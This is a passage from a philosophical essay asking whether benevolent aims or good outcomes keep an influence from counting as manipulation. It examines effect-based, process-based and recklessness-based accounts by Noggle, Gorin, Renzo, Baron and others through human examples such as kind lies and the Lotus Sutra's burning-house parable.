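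Benefit to the person, whether intended, actual or typical, doesn't affect the result of this test. If someone deceives you into taking a medicine you have refused, the influence meets both conditions even if the medicine cures you. If a con man deceives you into doing something you wanted to do all along, the influence seems to meet only one, even though he acts for his own profit. Goodin also distinguishes manipulation from wrongdoing. City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, a post about the book, notes that he found only a few of the kinds of manipulation he catalogued "ethically worrisome".

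The reference to the will gives a sensible result for surprise parties. Friends who invent a story to get someone to a restaurant deceive him, but if he loves surprise parties, they aren't working against his will, and few people would say his friends had manipulated him. The accusation would be more plausible if he hated surprise parties.

The test is less clear when someone wants incompatible things. The sister wants both to drive home and to stay alive. Judith Lichtenberg's essay *Paternalism, Manipulation, Freedom, and the Good* describes such conflicts as ordinary. People want a comfortable retirement but also more income now, or want to be fit but like ice cream. Some wants are about other wants, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but would rather not want it. Lichtenberg also warns that what people would want under ideal conditions is not the same as what they do want.

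That warning matters because well-meaning influencers usually believe the other person would agree with them if that person understood the situation. Greenspan describes academics who, for their students' sake, feign uncritical enthusiasm for their field and ignore problems that might deter a beginner. The students might share the aim of studying the subject if they fully understood it, but showing them everything at the start would put them off.

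If Goodin's test depends on what the students would want if they knew everything, the academics are not manipulating them. But the academics hide the problems because the students, as they are now, might not go along otherwise. Since Goodin is interested in how deception undermines resistance, it makes more sense to base the test on what people actually want at the time. On that reading, the academics' good intentions don't exempt them.

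The test is also unclear about what has to be against the person's will. In the wording quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is the interference, but in Barnhill's summary, it is what the person ends up doing. Someone who has asked her friends to help her stop drinking may be glad to stay sober and still not want them to lie to her about it. Their lie would be manipulation under the first version of the test but not under the second.

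### Hanna's test: worse deliberation

In a 2015 article, Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least some kinds of it, involves intentionally using non-rational means that worsen the other person's deliberation, as judged by objective standards. The test is therefore the actual effect on how the person thinks, not on how well the person's life goes.

Suppose a company that sells nicotine gum shows smokers frightening but accurate pictures of diseased lungs. It cares only about selling gum, but the pictures make smokers give a real danger the weight it deserves. This isn't manipulation on Hanna's test. Suppose instead that a woman shows the same pictures to a friend who panics easily, and he becomes too frightened to take in his doctor's advice about quitting. She chose a non-rational method and it made his deliberation worse, so her influence meets Hanna's conditions for manipulation, although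 she meant well and expected it to help.

This seems harsh on her, and many people would say that she blundered rather than manipulated him. But Hanna's test, unlike Noggle's, takes into account that the friend is thinking less clearly. He has a reason to complain about her method, whatever she believed. The same goes for the sincere cult leader's recruits, if they can no longer weigh whether to join.

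One difficulty is deciding what to compare the deliberation with. In the school cafeteria example, pupils who take whatever is at eye level weren't deliberating well when it was cake, and it isn't clear that they deliberate any worse when it is fruit. Some defenders of such arrangements go further and say that choosing the position deliberately can't be manipulative, because something has to be at eye level.

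The Stanford Encyclopedia answers this with a story about Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a packed subway car. He can't avoid bumping into people, and he takes advantage of this to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't make this bump legitimate. Even if Jones had pushed out a stranger to help him off the wrong train, it would still have been a shove. The story is a good answer to the argument that unavoidable influences are innocent. But it doesn't show that the fruit makes anyone's thinking worse, so a defender of the cafeteria could still appeal to Hanna's condition.

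Kind lies raise another problem. The sister reasons well from the belief that the roads are icy to the conclusion that she should stay. She does have a good reason to stay, because she is exhausted, but she doesn't act on that reason. Whether this counts as worse deliberation depends on what good deliberation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises this problem for all accounts of this type, since reasons can be objective or subjective, moral or prudential, and so on, and a manipulator may interfere with our response to some kinds and not others.

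### Irving, Tonya and the teacher

Writers on paternalism generally assume that a person can be manipulated for their own good. *Internal and External Paternalism* defines a paternalistic act by three conditions. The act limits a person's liberty or interferes with their decision-making; it does so against their will, without their consent, or without regard to their values or preferences; and it is done for their own good. The first condition is meant to include manipulation. If benefiting the person kept an influence from being manipulation, paternalistic manipulation could never succeed in benefiting anyone.

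There do seem to be such examples. Noggle doesn't specify how Irving keeps Tonya from going back to her abusive partner. Suppose Irving falsely tells her that the partner has moved in with somebody else. She stays away and is much safer for it. If she later finds out Irving made it up, she may be grateful and still say he manipulated her. A defender of the exemption would have to say that she is misusing the word "manipulated".

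Moti Gorin describes a similar case in one of his papers. A son tricks his mother into going to hospital. She has good reasons to go, and he knows it, but he doesn't use them to get her there. Gorin counts this as manipulation. In one of Stokke's examples of paternalistic lying, a teacher tells a student that she has good philosophical abilities, hoping that she will work harder and do better. If it works, the student benefits, and the claim may even be true by the end of the year, but it was still a lie when the teacher told it.

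These cases also challenge the idea that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, people's ability to run their own lives. Noggle imagines a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a course that opens up new careers and makes her better at examining her own views. The manipulation gives the student more control over her life than she would otherwise have had. Irving likewise helps Tonya stick to a decision she made for herself.

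Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong because of its effect on autonomy could accept that Irving and the teacher did nothing wrong. Noggle suggests it may be more plausible that they interfered with someone's autonomy for a while but increased it overall. That would explain why an honest method would have been better and why what they did may still have been justified. This account won't satisfy people who think it is wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even to give her more of it later.

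Marcia Baron looks at the influencer's character instead. She describes manipulativeness as a vice of excess, a matter of trying to influence others too much, in the wrong ways or for the wrong ends. The opposite vice belongs to the person who never gives helpful advice, or who lets a drunk guest drive home. The worried brother would also have failed his exhausted sister if he had said nothing and let her go. But that doesn't show that lying was the right way to avoid failing her, since he could have offered to take her home.

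Greenspan holds that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved, so the same feigned enthusiasm might be acceptable from a friend but not from a tutor. Sophie Gibert thinks manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right, never simply because it is manipulation. If she is right, Tonya's complaint against Irving depends on whether he infringed a right of hers, such as a right to the truth about her partner. Her safety alone wouldn't show that she had no such right.

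### Renzo: your goal, but my end

Massimo Renzo argues that good intentions don't remove the objection to manipulation. He starts from Immanuel Kant's principle that we should not treat people merely as means. According to Renzo, manipulators use our ability to act for reasons rather than switching it off, so that our own deliberation serves their ends. Iago's plan, for example, depends on Othello thinking about the handkerchief.

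Renzo argues that serving the other person's ends does not make paternalistic manipulation an exception. When Irving manipulates Tonya for the sake of her ends, getting her to her goal becomes an end of his own. Renzo concludes, "I am still imposing my end on you."

Adopting your goal can't be enough to make my influence an imposition. If you ask me the way to the station and I tell you, your getting there becomes my goal too, and I impose nothing. The imposition must lie in how I get you to act. So Renzo's argument is convincing only if we already agree that the influence worked in an objectionable way. It explains what Tonya could object to once we grant that a kind influence is manipulation, but it doesn't establish that claim.

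If Tonya had told Irving the week before, "Say whatever you have to, but don't let me go back," he could have told her the same lie, with the same benefit, but it would be much harder to say that he was imposing an end on her. He might still be manipulating her, though at her request. Her consent would do more to answer Renzo's objection than the benefit does.

### Manipulation without the bad name

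Alexander Fischer avoids much of this argument by dropping the assumption that manipulation is generally wrong. On his Pleasurable-Ends Model, which he developed partly with Christian Illies, a manipulator intentionally changes someone's feelings, emotions or moods by making some option seem pleasant or unpleasant. The person remains at least minimally free to choose otherwise.

The model is based on a distinction between reasons for choosing something. People may become vegans because they think animals matter in their own right, because they think the diet is healthy, or because they enjoy the food. A persuader might argue that animals matter, and a salesman might point out that the diet is useful for losing weight, while a manipulator makes the food seem delicious.

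One of Fischer's examples is a legend about Frederick the Great. Prussia was short of food in the 1740s, but the farmers wouldn't grow potatoes, even when ordered to. So the king had soldiers guard a potato field to make the crop look valuable. People became curious, and the potato helped to reduce hunger. Fischer counts this as manipulation, just like Iago's treatment of Othello. He regards manipulation much as Aristotle regarded rhetoric, as a tool that good and bad people can use for good and bad purposes.

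On this model, neither a kind aim nor a good result affects whether an influence counts as manipulation. That makes the model easier to apply than Barnhill's definition and lets us call Frederick a manipulator without having to criticise him. But the model is too narrow in one way. Dunstan describes a ticket seller who deceives a passenger about the platform so that the passenger gets on the wrong train. The seller hasn't made the journey seem any more pleasant, so on Fischer's model this would be deception but not manipulation. In another way the model is very broad, since a man who wears cologne on a date is also trying to make something seem pleasant.

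It also makes the label less useful. We would have to point to the lie to give the worried brother a reason to look for an honest method next time. Noggle similarly points out that under any neutral definition, we still need to know why the wrongful cases are wrong.

### The burning house

The Lotus Sutra, a roughly two-thousand-year-old Buddhist scripture from India, contains a story that raises this question. A rich man's house catches fire while his children are playing inside. He calls to them to get out, but they don't understand what fire is or why it is dangerous, and they keep playing. He knows what toys they like, so he tells them that there are carts drawn by goats, deer and oxen outside the gate, and that they can have whichever they want. They rush out, and when they ask for the carts he gives each of them a far more splendid carriage, drawn by a white ox.

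The Buddha then asks his disciple Shariputra whether the father was guilty of falsehood. Shariputra says he was not and, in Burton Watson's translation, gives several reasons. The children escaped with their lives, which was already a kind of plaything. Even if the father had given them no cart at all, he would not have been guilty, because he had decided beforehand to use a device to get them out. He also had boundless wealth and wanted to benefit his children, so he gave them large carriages. The Buddha approves of this answer.

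Shariputra appeals both to what the children received and to what their father meant to do. The carriages are a reason to say that the children have nothing to complain of, since they got more than he promised. But the gift doesn't make it true that there were goat carts at the gate. If the father knew there weren't any, he had already told his children something he believed to be false when he gave them the carriages.

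In the version with no carts at all, the argument rests entirely on the father's purpose. Shariputra says that there was no falsehood, not just that a father in a burning house may tell a lie. So he uses the good aim to answer the identification question, at least about lying. Using it to answer the evaluation question would have been easier, because hardly anyone would blame a father for lying to save his children from a fire, whereas it is much harder to believe that he didn't lie.

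The effect tests give mixed results here. The children's false belief was very likely to be in their interest, so on a narrow reading of Barnhill's clause the father didn't manipulate them. On Goodin's test, the result depends on whether we consider their wish to go on playing or their presumed wish not to burn. On Hanna's test, the father could hardly have made their deliberation about the fire worse, because they weren't deliberating about it. Unlike the brother with the icy roads, he also tried an honest warning first.

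The three kinds of cart in the story stand for three Buddhist paths, and the Buddha is explaining why he taught them as separate paths when there is really only one. Buddhists use the term "skilful means" for teaching people in whatever way will help them, given what they can understand. Asking whether the father lied therefore also means asking whether the Buddha did.

Scholars disagree about how far anyone else may follow the example. Damien Keown argues that texts about skilful means describe what buddhas and very advanced bodhisattvas (those on the way to becoming buddhas) do, and aren't meant as rules for ordinary people. Charles Goodman, in a 2011 article on paternalist deception in the Lotus Sutra, points out that the father deceives small children who can't understand the danger, but the text uses the story to defend deceiving adults. He explains this by the Mahayana Buddhist view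 that ordinary adults are deeply irrational too, which he thinks modern psychology gives some support. He concludes that some spiritual teachers may be permitted to deceive their students for their benefit, but that politicians aren't qualified for such power.

Both scholars are mainly concerned with who may deceive people, and neither restriction depends on the children having been better off. That focus seems right. We easily agree with the father because we know that the house is on fire. A teacher who deceives adults for their own good may be as sure as the father that the deception helps them, and be wrong.

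### When things turn out well by luck

None of the three effect tests exempts an influence just because the influencer meant to help. Under Barnhill's test, good intentions do not excuse an influence that is likely to be bad for the person. Under Goodin's, they do not excuse one that is deceptive and against the person's will, and under Hanna's, they do not excuse one that is non-rational and clouds the person's thinking.

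A good result isn't a defence on these tests either, although people who influence others often appeal to one. Suppose the brother who wants a babysitter lies about the ice, and that night a lorry overturns on the road his sister would have taken. His lie may have saved her life. If actual benefit kept an influence from being manipulation, he would not have manipulated her, but the worried brother would have manipulated his sister, because she fell down the stairs. Neither brother could have known this when he spoke, and his sister could not have known whether to complain until the night was over.

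This is a good reason to reject the stronger version of Barnhill's view that Klenk and Dunstan discuss. Barnhill's own wording avoids the problem, since the lorry doesn't affect what was typical or likely. The result of Hanna's test does depend partly on luck, because the woman with the frightening pictures couldn't be sure how her friend would react. But at least the effect in question is on the friend's thinking, and the woman could have noticed that he was panicking and stopped.

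Effects still matter to how bad an influence is. Noggle thinks it plausible that manipulation is worse when it harms someone. The benefit to Tonya presumably counts for something in Irving's favour, too. We can accept both points without making an influence's effects determine whether it is manipulation.

There is also a practical reason not to exempt influences that benefit the person. In her 2022 chapter, Barnhill argues that we shouldn't spend too long deciding whether an influence is really manipulation. When people call something manipulative, she would rather find out which feature bothers them and whether it is a problem. She worries that a tidy definition could exclude troubling influences before anyone has examined them. The exemption would do this to paternalistic influences in particular, because once we had established that the sister was better off staying, we would have no reason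 to ask about the ice.

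## Testing by process: how does the influence work on the person?

On a process-based account, an influence is manipulation because of how it works on the person. The sister stayed because she believed something false about ice on the roads, and this is true whether her brother wanted a babysitter or feared for her life. His final aim comes before the influence and any benefit comes after it, so neither affects whether it is manipulation. If two people use the same technique on someone and it works in the same way, either both of them manipulate her or neither does.

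The hard part is saying which ways of influencing a person are manipulative. Philosophers who have tried to be more exact have mostly ended up mentioning intentions again.

### Getting round a person's reasoning

People often say that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with subliminal advertising as most people imagine it, probably inaccurately. If a message saying "Drink Coke" could change what people did without engaging their reasoning, it would clearly manipulate them. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) uses a different example, taken from the philosopher Alfred Mele. A dean wants Beth, an academic in the department, to work harder and hires psychologists to brainwash her into it, so her own reasoning plays no part in the change.

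A good aim makes no difference on this account. The dean might sincerely believe that Beth will be happier as a productive scholar, and a health ministry might replace "Drink Coke" with "Eat fruit". Both would still be manipulating people, because neither gives them a chance to think about it.

But few everyday manipulators can do anything like this. Gorin imagines Jones, a presidential candidate who quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives, although he strongly doubts that God exists. Jones needs his audience to reason, because they have to notice that he sounds like one of them and take this as a reason to vote for him. Irving's guilt trips and nagging don't completely bypass Tonya's thinking either, so the account is too narrow.

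A less demanding test might count any non-rational influence on someone's decisions as manipulation. Joseph Raz writes that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions", which fits playing on people's emotions. In another of Gorin's cases, officials want a law that would increase their power and enrich their backers, so they frighten the public into seeing it as a security measure. The citizens still reason, but their fear makes them give too much weight to any promise of safety.

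If every non-rational influence were manipulation, the term would cover too much. Health officials who show graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs, or of crashes caused by texting at the wheel, are using fear and may tell people nothing new. Someone who asks a bully to imagine being on the receiving end may be appealing to feelings more than facts. A candidate who wears a suit to a job interview hopes to make a good impression, though one day's clothes are poor evidence of what someone is usually like. All these people would count as manipulators, and the health officials' good aim would not excuse them, though it is hard to see what they have done that needs excusing.

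Fearing a real danger is reasonable, so we could instead count appeals to emotion as rational, but we would still have to say which of them are manipulative. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) suggests a looser formula, on which manipulation "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". The formula is meant to capture many cases, not all. It covers the dean and the frightening officials, and it doesn't exempt kind people, who can be disrespectful too. But people who disagree about whether the lung pictures are manipulative will probably also disagree about whether they are disrespectful.

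### Hidden influence

A more definite proposal is that manipulation works by escaping the person's notice. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested a version of this in 1981. In an influential 2019 article, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum write that "manipulation is hidden influence". They mean influencing people in ways they aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of.

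One of Gorin's medical cases fits this well. Ms Jackson is ninety and has perhaps six months to live. She wants an expensive treatment for an ailment that isn't life-threatening, and Dr Rasmussin thinks it should go to someone who would live long enough to benefit. He has already decided not to provide it, but doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. So he tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients don't survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do. She decides it is too risky. If he had told her the survival rate instead, she would have kept demanding the treatment.

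Everything she has heard about the risk is true, and she has thought about it, but she hasn't noticed that the wording determined her decision. Dr Rasmussin's motives are partly kind, since he wants to spare her feelings and help another patient, but this doesn't make the influence any less hidden. On this account he manipulated her, and he would have done so even if he had only wanted to avoid an argument.

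The account also explains why people resent manipulation. If running your own life involves reflecting critically on what moves you, then influences you don't notice interfere with it, because you can't reflect on them. On this account, well-meaning influencers can address the problem by being open. Dr Rasmussin, for example, could have given Ms Jackson both figures and told her that people tend to react differently to them.

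An influence can be open and still be manipulative, though. Suppose a mother rings her grown-up son every Sunday and sighs about how empty the house is. He knows what she is doing, but he drives over anyway, feeling guiltier than he thinks he should. Nagging and peer pressure are at least as obvious. In *Online manipulation*, Klenk likewise treats overt manipulation as a reason to look for a different account.

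Defenders of hiddenness can reply that it is the influencer's intention that has to be hidden. Radim Belohrad writes that manipulators always project intentions different from their real ones. But when a teenager nags a parent for a new phone, the intention is plain. Gregory Whitfield requires only that manipulators be able to deny their intentions plausibly, and the teenager may not be able to do even that.

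Looking for hidden intentions is also a poor test when the influencer is kind. The worried brother could openly tell his sister that he wants her to stay because he is afraid for her, and then lie about the ice. He would still be hiding his intention to deceive her, but so does every liar, and this doesn't help explain what is manipulative about the mother's sighs.

### Good reasons used as levers

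Gorin rejects the idea that manipulation must bypass or subvert a person's reasoning. He considers several possible meanings of "subvert" and finds a counterexample to each.

Perhaps manipulators actively interfere with someone's thinking. Gorin adapts an example of this from Eric Cave, who has written about influence that engages people's unconscious motives. A man has grudgingly agreed to go to a play. Halfway there he sets off his companion's compulsion to check the stove, so she turns back and they miss the play. But Dr Rasmussin took advantage of a weakness Ms Jackson already had, without putting anything into her mind that stopped her from thinking.

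Gorin uses a kind influence as a counterexample to the idea that manipulators prevent reasoning from helping people achieve their own ends. A severely depressed patient has a considered view about what to do but finds it difficult to act on while she is ill. Her doctor words the odds so that she makes the decision she thinks best. The wording serves her ends and "functions as a kind of proxy for the rational capacities".

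Gorin says the doctor still manipulates the patient. He suspects that anyone who disagrees is assuming that manipulation must be wrong. He thinks it isn't even pro tanto wrong here, because the patient isn't responding well enough to reasons and the doctor is steering her towards something she has good reason to do from her own point of view. So the features that make the case look kind help answer the evaluation question but don't change the answer to the identification question.

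Gorin also argues that you can manipulate someone using only good reasons. Suppose a man intends to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time. To win your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, making claims you can easily check, and criticising liars. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks that if you read about his plan in his diary a year later, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along.

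His other example is Green, who runs for president only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she can't win on that issue, so she adopts the most popular policies on everything else and argues for them persuasively. We can even suppose they are the right policies. She wins and starts cutting emissions, which most of her voters didn't want.

In a later chapter on paternalistic manipulation, Gorin describes manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". A thermometer tracks the temperature because it would show a lower reading on a colder day. Likewise, an adviser tracks reasons if different reasons would have changed her advice. The man with the diary gave good advice only because it won your trust, and he would have flattered you if that had worked better.

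The word "deliberately" makes this a mixed account, because the influencer must knowingly use a method that isn't guided by whether there are good reasons. A good final aim doesn't change that. Green aims to prevent what she considers the most serious problem people face, but Gorin still thinks she acts manipulatively. The worried brother has an excellent reason for wanting his sister to stay, but he would have told her the same story about the ice on a warm, dry night. When he tells her that she looks tired because she does, his influence is guided by the reasons and he isn't manipulating her.

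In the diary case, Gorin looks at much more than process. An honest friend could have given you the same advice in the same words, and you would have formed the same true beliefs about the matters you discussed. If the person in the diary case manipulated you and the honest friend didn't, the difference lies in why each chose those words.

The example may not show as much as Gorin wants, either. He stresses that you had good reason to trust the man and that the man never told the lie. But you presumably also believed he was dealing with you in good faith, and he wasn't. Someone who thinks manipulation has to lead people into error could point to this false belief. Green's voters may also have been wrong about what she would do first.

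Gorin also objects that Noggle's 1996 theory leaves out paternalistic manipulation, because a kind manipulator thinks that good reasons support the resulting behaviour. The objection seems unfair, because Noggle sets standards for beliefs, desires and emotions rather than for behaviour. A sensible decision can rest on a false belief, as the sister's does.

### The right decision for the wrong reason

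Massimo Renzo's definition, from a 2025 article on why manipulation is wrong, applies directly to the sister's decision. He writes that manipulating people involves "intentionally interfering with their efforts to adequately respond to their reasons for action". The manipulator does this so that they fall short. They may not act as their reasons recommend, or they may act that way but for the wrong reason.

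The sister falls short in the second way. She has good reason to stay, because she is exhausted, but she stays because she believes her brother's lie about ice. Under Hanna's test, it was unclear whether the kind lie had made her deliberation worse, since she reasoned well from what her brother told her. Renzo doesn't need to find a flaw in her reasoning, because he thinks manipulators use people's own reasoning to undermine their efforts to respond to the reasons they really have.

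To apply the definition, we have to know which reasons count. Another of Gorin's cases shows why this is difficult. After long reflection, Jacques has concluded that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over calmly, accepts them and kills himself.

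If Jacques's reasons are the ones that follow from his own convictions, James has helped him respond to them and hasn't manipulated him by Renzo's definition. But if people have reasons to live regardless of what they believe, James has used Jacques's reasoning to lead him away from those reasons.

The choice between these standards matters less with kind lies. Suppose a smoker sees no reason to quit, and a friend gets him to stop by inventing a story about contaminated tobacco. The friend has manipulated him by either standard. By his own standard, the smoker had reason to keep smoking and failed to, while by an objective standard he did the right thing for the wrong reason.

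Renzo also requires an intention, and as with Noggle's 1996 theory, it matters whether manipulators have to want the person to go wrong. Renzo can't require that, because he argues that his objection to manipulation applies to paternalistic manipulation too. He presumably means that the influencer intends to move the person by something that isn't a good reason, whatever the influencer ultimately wants. The brother can change this immediate aim by drawing her attention to how tired she is, but not by caring about her more.

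### When a mistake does the work

Noggle defends his current theory, the Mistake Account, in a 2025 book. According to its publisher, Oxford University Press, the book's central idea is that all ordinary manipulation is "mistake-inducing". As in his earlier theory, the mistake may be a false belief or an inappropriate emotion. It may also be an akratic choice, which is a choice against one's own better judgment.

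In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle extends the Mistake Account to pressure by arguing that manipulative pressure works only if the person acts akratically, that is, against their own better judgment. The parent who buys the phone knows that the teenager doesn't need it and that giving in will encourage more nagging, but can't face another evening of it. No one has lied or hidden anything, but the parent makes the mistake of doing something they think is a bad idea. The Mistake Account can therefore handle nagging, which was a problem for the view that manipulation is hidden influence.

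Noggle's view is less successful with Klenk's example of the husband who threatens to hurt himself unless his wife eats the food he has cooked. She may sensibly decide that eating dinner is better than letting him get hurt. If so, she acts on her best judgment and makes no mistake, but the husband still seems manipulative. Noggle could reply that this is a threat, and so closer to coercion. That is a reasonable reply about this husband, but people also give in sensibly to sulking and sighing, which are hardly threats of force.

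Joel Rudinow describes a different kind of case, in which a man pretends to be suicidal to get into a psychiatric ward. He fools a police officer, who takes him to hospital and asks for him to be admitted. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him. Noggle agrees that it seems correct to say she was manipulated, even though she made no mistake. He distinguishes changing a person's situation, as in this case, from tampering with the person's psychology, but admits that it is hard to say where one ends and the other begins.

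The Mistake Account has an unexpected result for kind pressure. Suppose a man has decided to give up smoking, and his wife nags him until he throws away his last packet. She has got him to do what he already thought best, so he does not seem to have made a mistake. But if he has thought it over and would rather go on smoking, and her nagging gets him to throw the packet away against his better judgment, then on this account she has manipulated him. She wants him to be healthy in both cases and nags him in the same words, but her nagging moves him towards his own judgment in the first case and away from it in the second.

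The same reasoning applies to Irving and Tonya. If he only nags her not to return to her abusive partner, he is holding her to a decision she made for herself, and the theory may clear him of manipulation. If he makes up a story about the partner, the theory doesn't clear him, because she acts on a false belief.

### Whose mistake, and does anyone have to intend it?

In 1996, Noggle judged whether an influence was manipulative by the influencer's own ideals, and Werner was still discussing that version of the theory in 2024. Noggle's later wording is different. In 2020 he defined manipulation as "the attempt to get someone to make a mistake", which describes what the influencer is trying to do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia, he summarises the 2025 theory as treating manipulation as "influence that operates by inducing a mistake", which describes how the influence works.

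A short definition is weak evidence that Noggle no longer requires any intention. But in the encyclopedia article, which he revised in March 2026, he says that Marcia Baron and Kate Manne offer "compelling reasons" to think it too strong to require something like an intention to lead the person astray. He required much the same thing in 1996. He doesn't say in the article what should replace that requirement.

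The short definition also doesn't settle whose standard makes something a mistake. The encyclopedia article cites Noggle's 1996 paper, but not his 2025 book, for the influencer's standard. Two features of the newer theory also fit that standard badly. When a parent gives in to nagging, this is akratic because it goes against the parent's own judgment, whatever the teenager thinks. Noggle also now holds that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. If the brother lies about the ice but the roads have frozen, his sister's belief is true, so it is hard to see what mistake could make his influence bad. This suggests that there has to be a real mistake, not just something the influencer considers one.

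Taken literally, the two definitions disagree about several versions of the brother's story:

| What happens | "The attempt to get someone to make a mistake" | "Influence that operates by inducing a mistake" |
|---|---|---|
| He lies about the ice, and she believes him and stays | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| He lies, but she doesn't believe him and drives home | Manipulation | Attempted manipulation at most |
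| He lies, but the roads really are icy, and she stays | Manipulation | Apparently not, since her belief is true |
| He is honestly wrong about the ice, and she stays | Not manipulation | Manipulation, unless it also requires some intention or fault |

Honest mistakes are the best reason to keep some kind of intention in a theory of manipulation. A weather forecaster who mistakenly predicts ice hasn't manipulated the people who stay at home because of that false belief. It isn't obvious how a theory based only on how the influence works could exclude this case. But such a theory would need to add an intention about the belief, not about the person's welfare. Nothing in the table depends on whether the brother wanted a babysitter or was worried.

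Noggle restates the theory in a paper listed in the Journal of Practical Ethics' *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026), as part of a debate with Shlomo Cohen. The debate's editors, Gabriel De Marco and Ben Davies, planned a September 2026 issue in which each philosopher presents his own view and answers the other's, and a March 2027 issue with comments by four more authors.

Cohen doubts that manipulative pressure works through akrasia. He also questions whether mistakes are bad in the right way to explain what is bad about manipulation. If you add up a restaurant bill wrongly, nobody has wronged you, but if a waiter confused you on purpose, you have a complaint against the waiter. Noggle acknowledges a related worry, that people often experience manipulation as a violation. He could answer that it matters who caused the mistake and why, but then part of what is bad about manipulation would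 lie in the manipulator's intentions.

The two also disagree about harmless kindness. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation isn't inherently wrong, because no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. It also helps people cooperate and overcome psychological barriers when reasoning with them would be useless or make things worse.

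A host might see that a guest is too nervous to talk to anyone, and joke with him until he relaxes. Cohen counts the use of non-rational influences to calm people's insecurities as manipulation, but sees nothing wrong with it. On the Mistake Account, the joking isn't manipulation if the guest was wrong to think that everyone would find him dull, because the host has eased a fear that didn't fit the facts. But if she calms him by pretending that the other guests have been asking about him, she is manipulating him, because she has replaced one mistake with another.

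### Therapy, brainwashing and the return of the aim

Process theorists still have to answer Noggle's old objection that a list of bad techniques would condemn therapy along with brainwashing. The natural way to tell therapy from brainwashing is to ask what the influencer is trying to do, which seems to make the aim part of the test again.

A process theorist can reply that how an influence works includes whether it makes the person see their situation more or less accurately. The officials who wanted more power made citizens more afraid than the danger warranted. The pictures of diseased lungs also use fear, but they make smokers take seriously a danger they tend to ignore.

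This difference doesn't depend on anyone's final aim. Even if the officials sincerely think the law will save lives, exaggerating the threat to get it passed leaves citizens seeing their situation less clearly. A selfish aim doesn't make an influence manipulative either, as with the company selling nicotine gum. If an insurer shows drivers a film about texting at the wheel just to cut its claims, and the drivers then take the risk as seriously as they should, it hasn't manipulated them. Likewise, the therapist who treats a drinker's cravings could be doing it only for the fee.

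However, an influence can improve someone's choice without improving her understanding, and kind influencers often confuse the two. Gorin's depressed patient makes the decision she thinks best, but the doctor's wording of the odds has given her a lopsided impression of the risk, which happens to cancel out some of the effect of her depression. So it makes sense to agree with Gorin that the doctor manipulates her.

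The therapist's conditioning may not show the drinker anything either, but when it succeeds, his desires fit what he already believes about drinking, and he doesn't have to be wrong about anything for that fit to last. The doctor's method leaves the depression as it was and adds another distortion. Anyone who thinks two distortions are harmless if they cancel out will see less difference between the two cases.

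The reply also needs a standard for what counts as seeing better, and well-meaning people tend to use their own. In a book about how businesses exploit people's weaknesses, George Akerlof and Robert Shiller call some sales and marketing practices manipulative. Sarah Skwire objects that they do so because they consider the customers' choices irrational, and that this shows contempt for people poorer than themselves. Whether or not she is right about the book, a process theorist who reasoned this way would be judging the customers' choices and guessing how the practices influenced them.

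To avoid this, we have to look for a particular mistake. An expensive loan doesn't by itself show that the borrower made one, so we would want to know whether, for example, she misunderstood the interest rate or signed against her better judgment because the salesman wouldn't leave. We have to look for mistakes even when we approve of the choice, since a man may give up smoking because he believes something false.

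Some influences improve a person's understanding in one way and worsen it in another. The insurer's film might show only the most horrific crashes, so that drivers pay attention to the danger but greatly overestimate how common such crashes are. The Mistake Account suggests that whether the film manipulates a driver depends on which of these effects changed her behaviour. If she puts her phone away because she has realised that she can't watch the road while reading a message, her overestimate is a side effect. If she would have gone on texting had she known the true figures, the mistake changed her behaviour, even if it also saved her life. In practice it may be impossible to tell which happened, and the driver herself may not know.

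## Testing by carelessness, or by several signs together

Some people manipulate others without planning to mislead them. A toddler may have learned that crying gets her carried upstairs, but she has no opinion about how much sympathy her father should feel, so she can hardly be trying to make him feel too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a theory's implying that children can't act manipulatively as a problem for the theory, and raises a similar worry about people who manipulate out of habit. Kind people can have such habits too, as when a woman who has spent thirty years getting her anxious husband out of the house coaxes, teases and fibs without noticing.

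### Manipulating without meaning to

Marcia Baron thinks "a combination of intent and recklessness" is enough for manipulation. The manipulator aims to get someone to do something and is reckless about how she does it. She needn't be aware of her own intention or want the other person to go wrong.

Baron also notes that it would sound strange to apologise for manipulating someone by saying that you didn't mean to and hadn't realised. In their 2022 chapter *Online manipulation*, Fleur Jongepier and Klenk connect this with the idea that manipulators must at least be able to form intentions and act on them. This requirement is much weaker than Noggle's in 1996, because it doesn't specify what the intention has to be about. The apology also sounds less strange from someone who meant well. The anxious man's wife might say that she only wanted him to have a nice day and now sees how she was working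 on him.

Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who buys extravagant presents for relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. As Manne tells it, Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend to. Anyone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan is manipulative. But generosity alone wouldn't explain why she chooses those relatives. Joan may sincerely believe that she just likes giving presents and be wrong about herself, and someone who says they were only trying to help may be wrong in the same way.

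Baron's formula doesn't specify what a manipulator is reckless about. In an earlier paper, which *An Elusive Concept* quotes, she says that manipulativeness reflects a failure to see others as rational, or "an impatience over the nuisance of having to treat them as rational". People who look after someone every day know this impatience well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Baron's idea of manipulativeness as an excess of influence may not distinguish it from coercion. The idea also seems to cover someone who keeps offering sound arguments to a person who has made it clear that the arguments are unwelcome.

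### Klenk's argument from open manipulation

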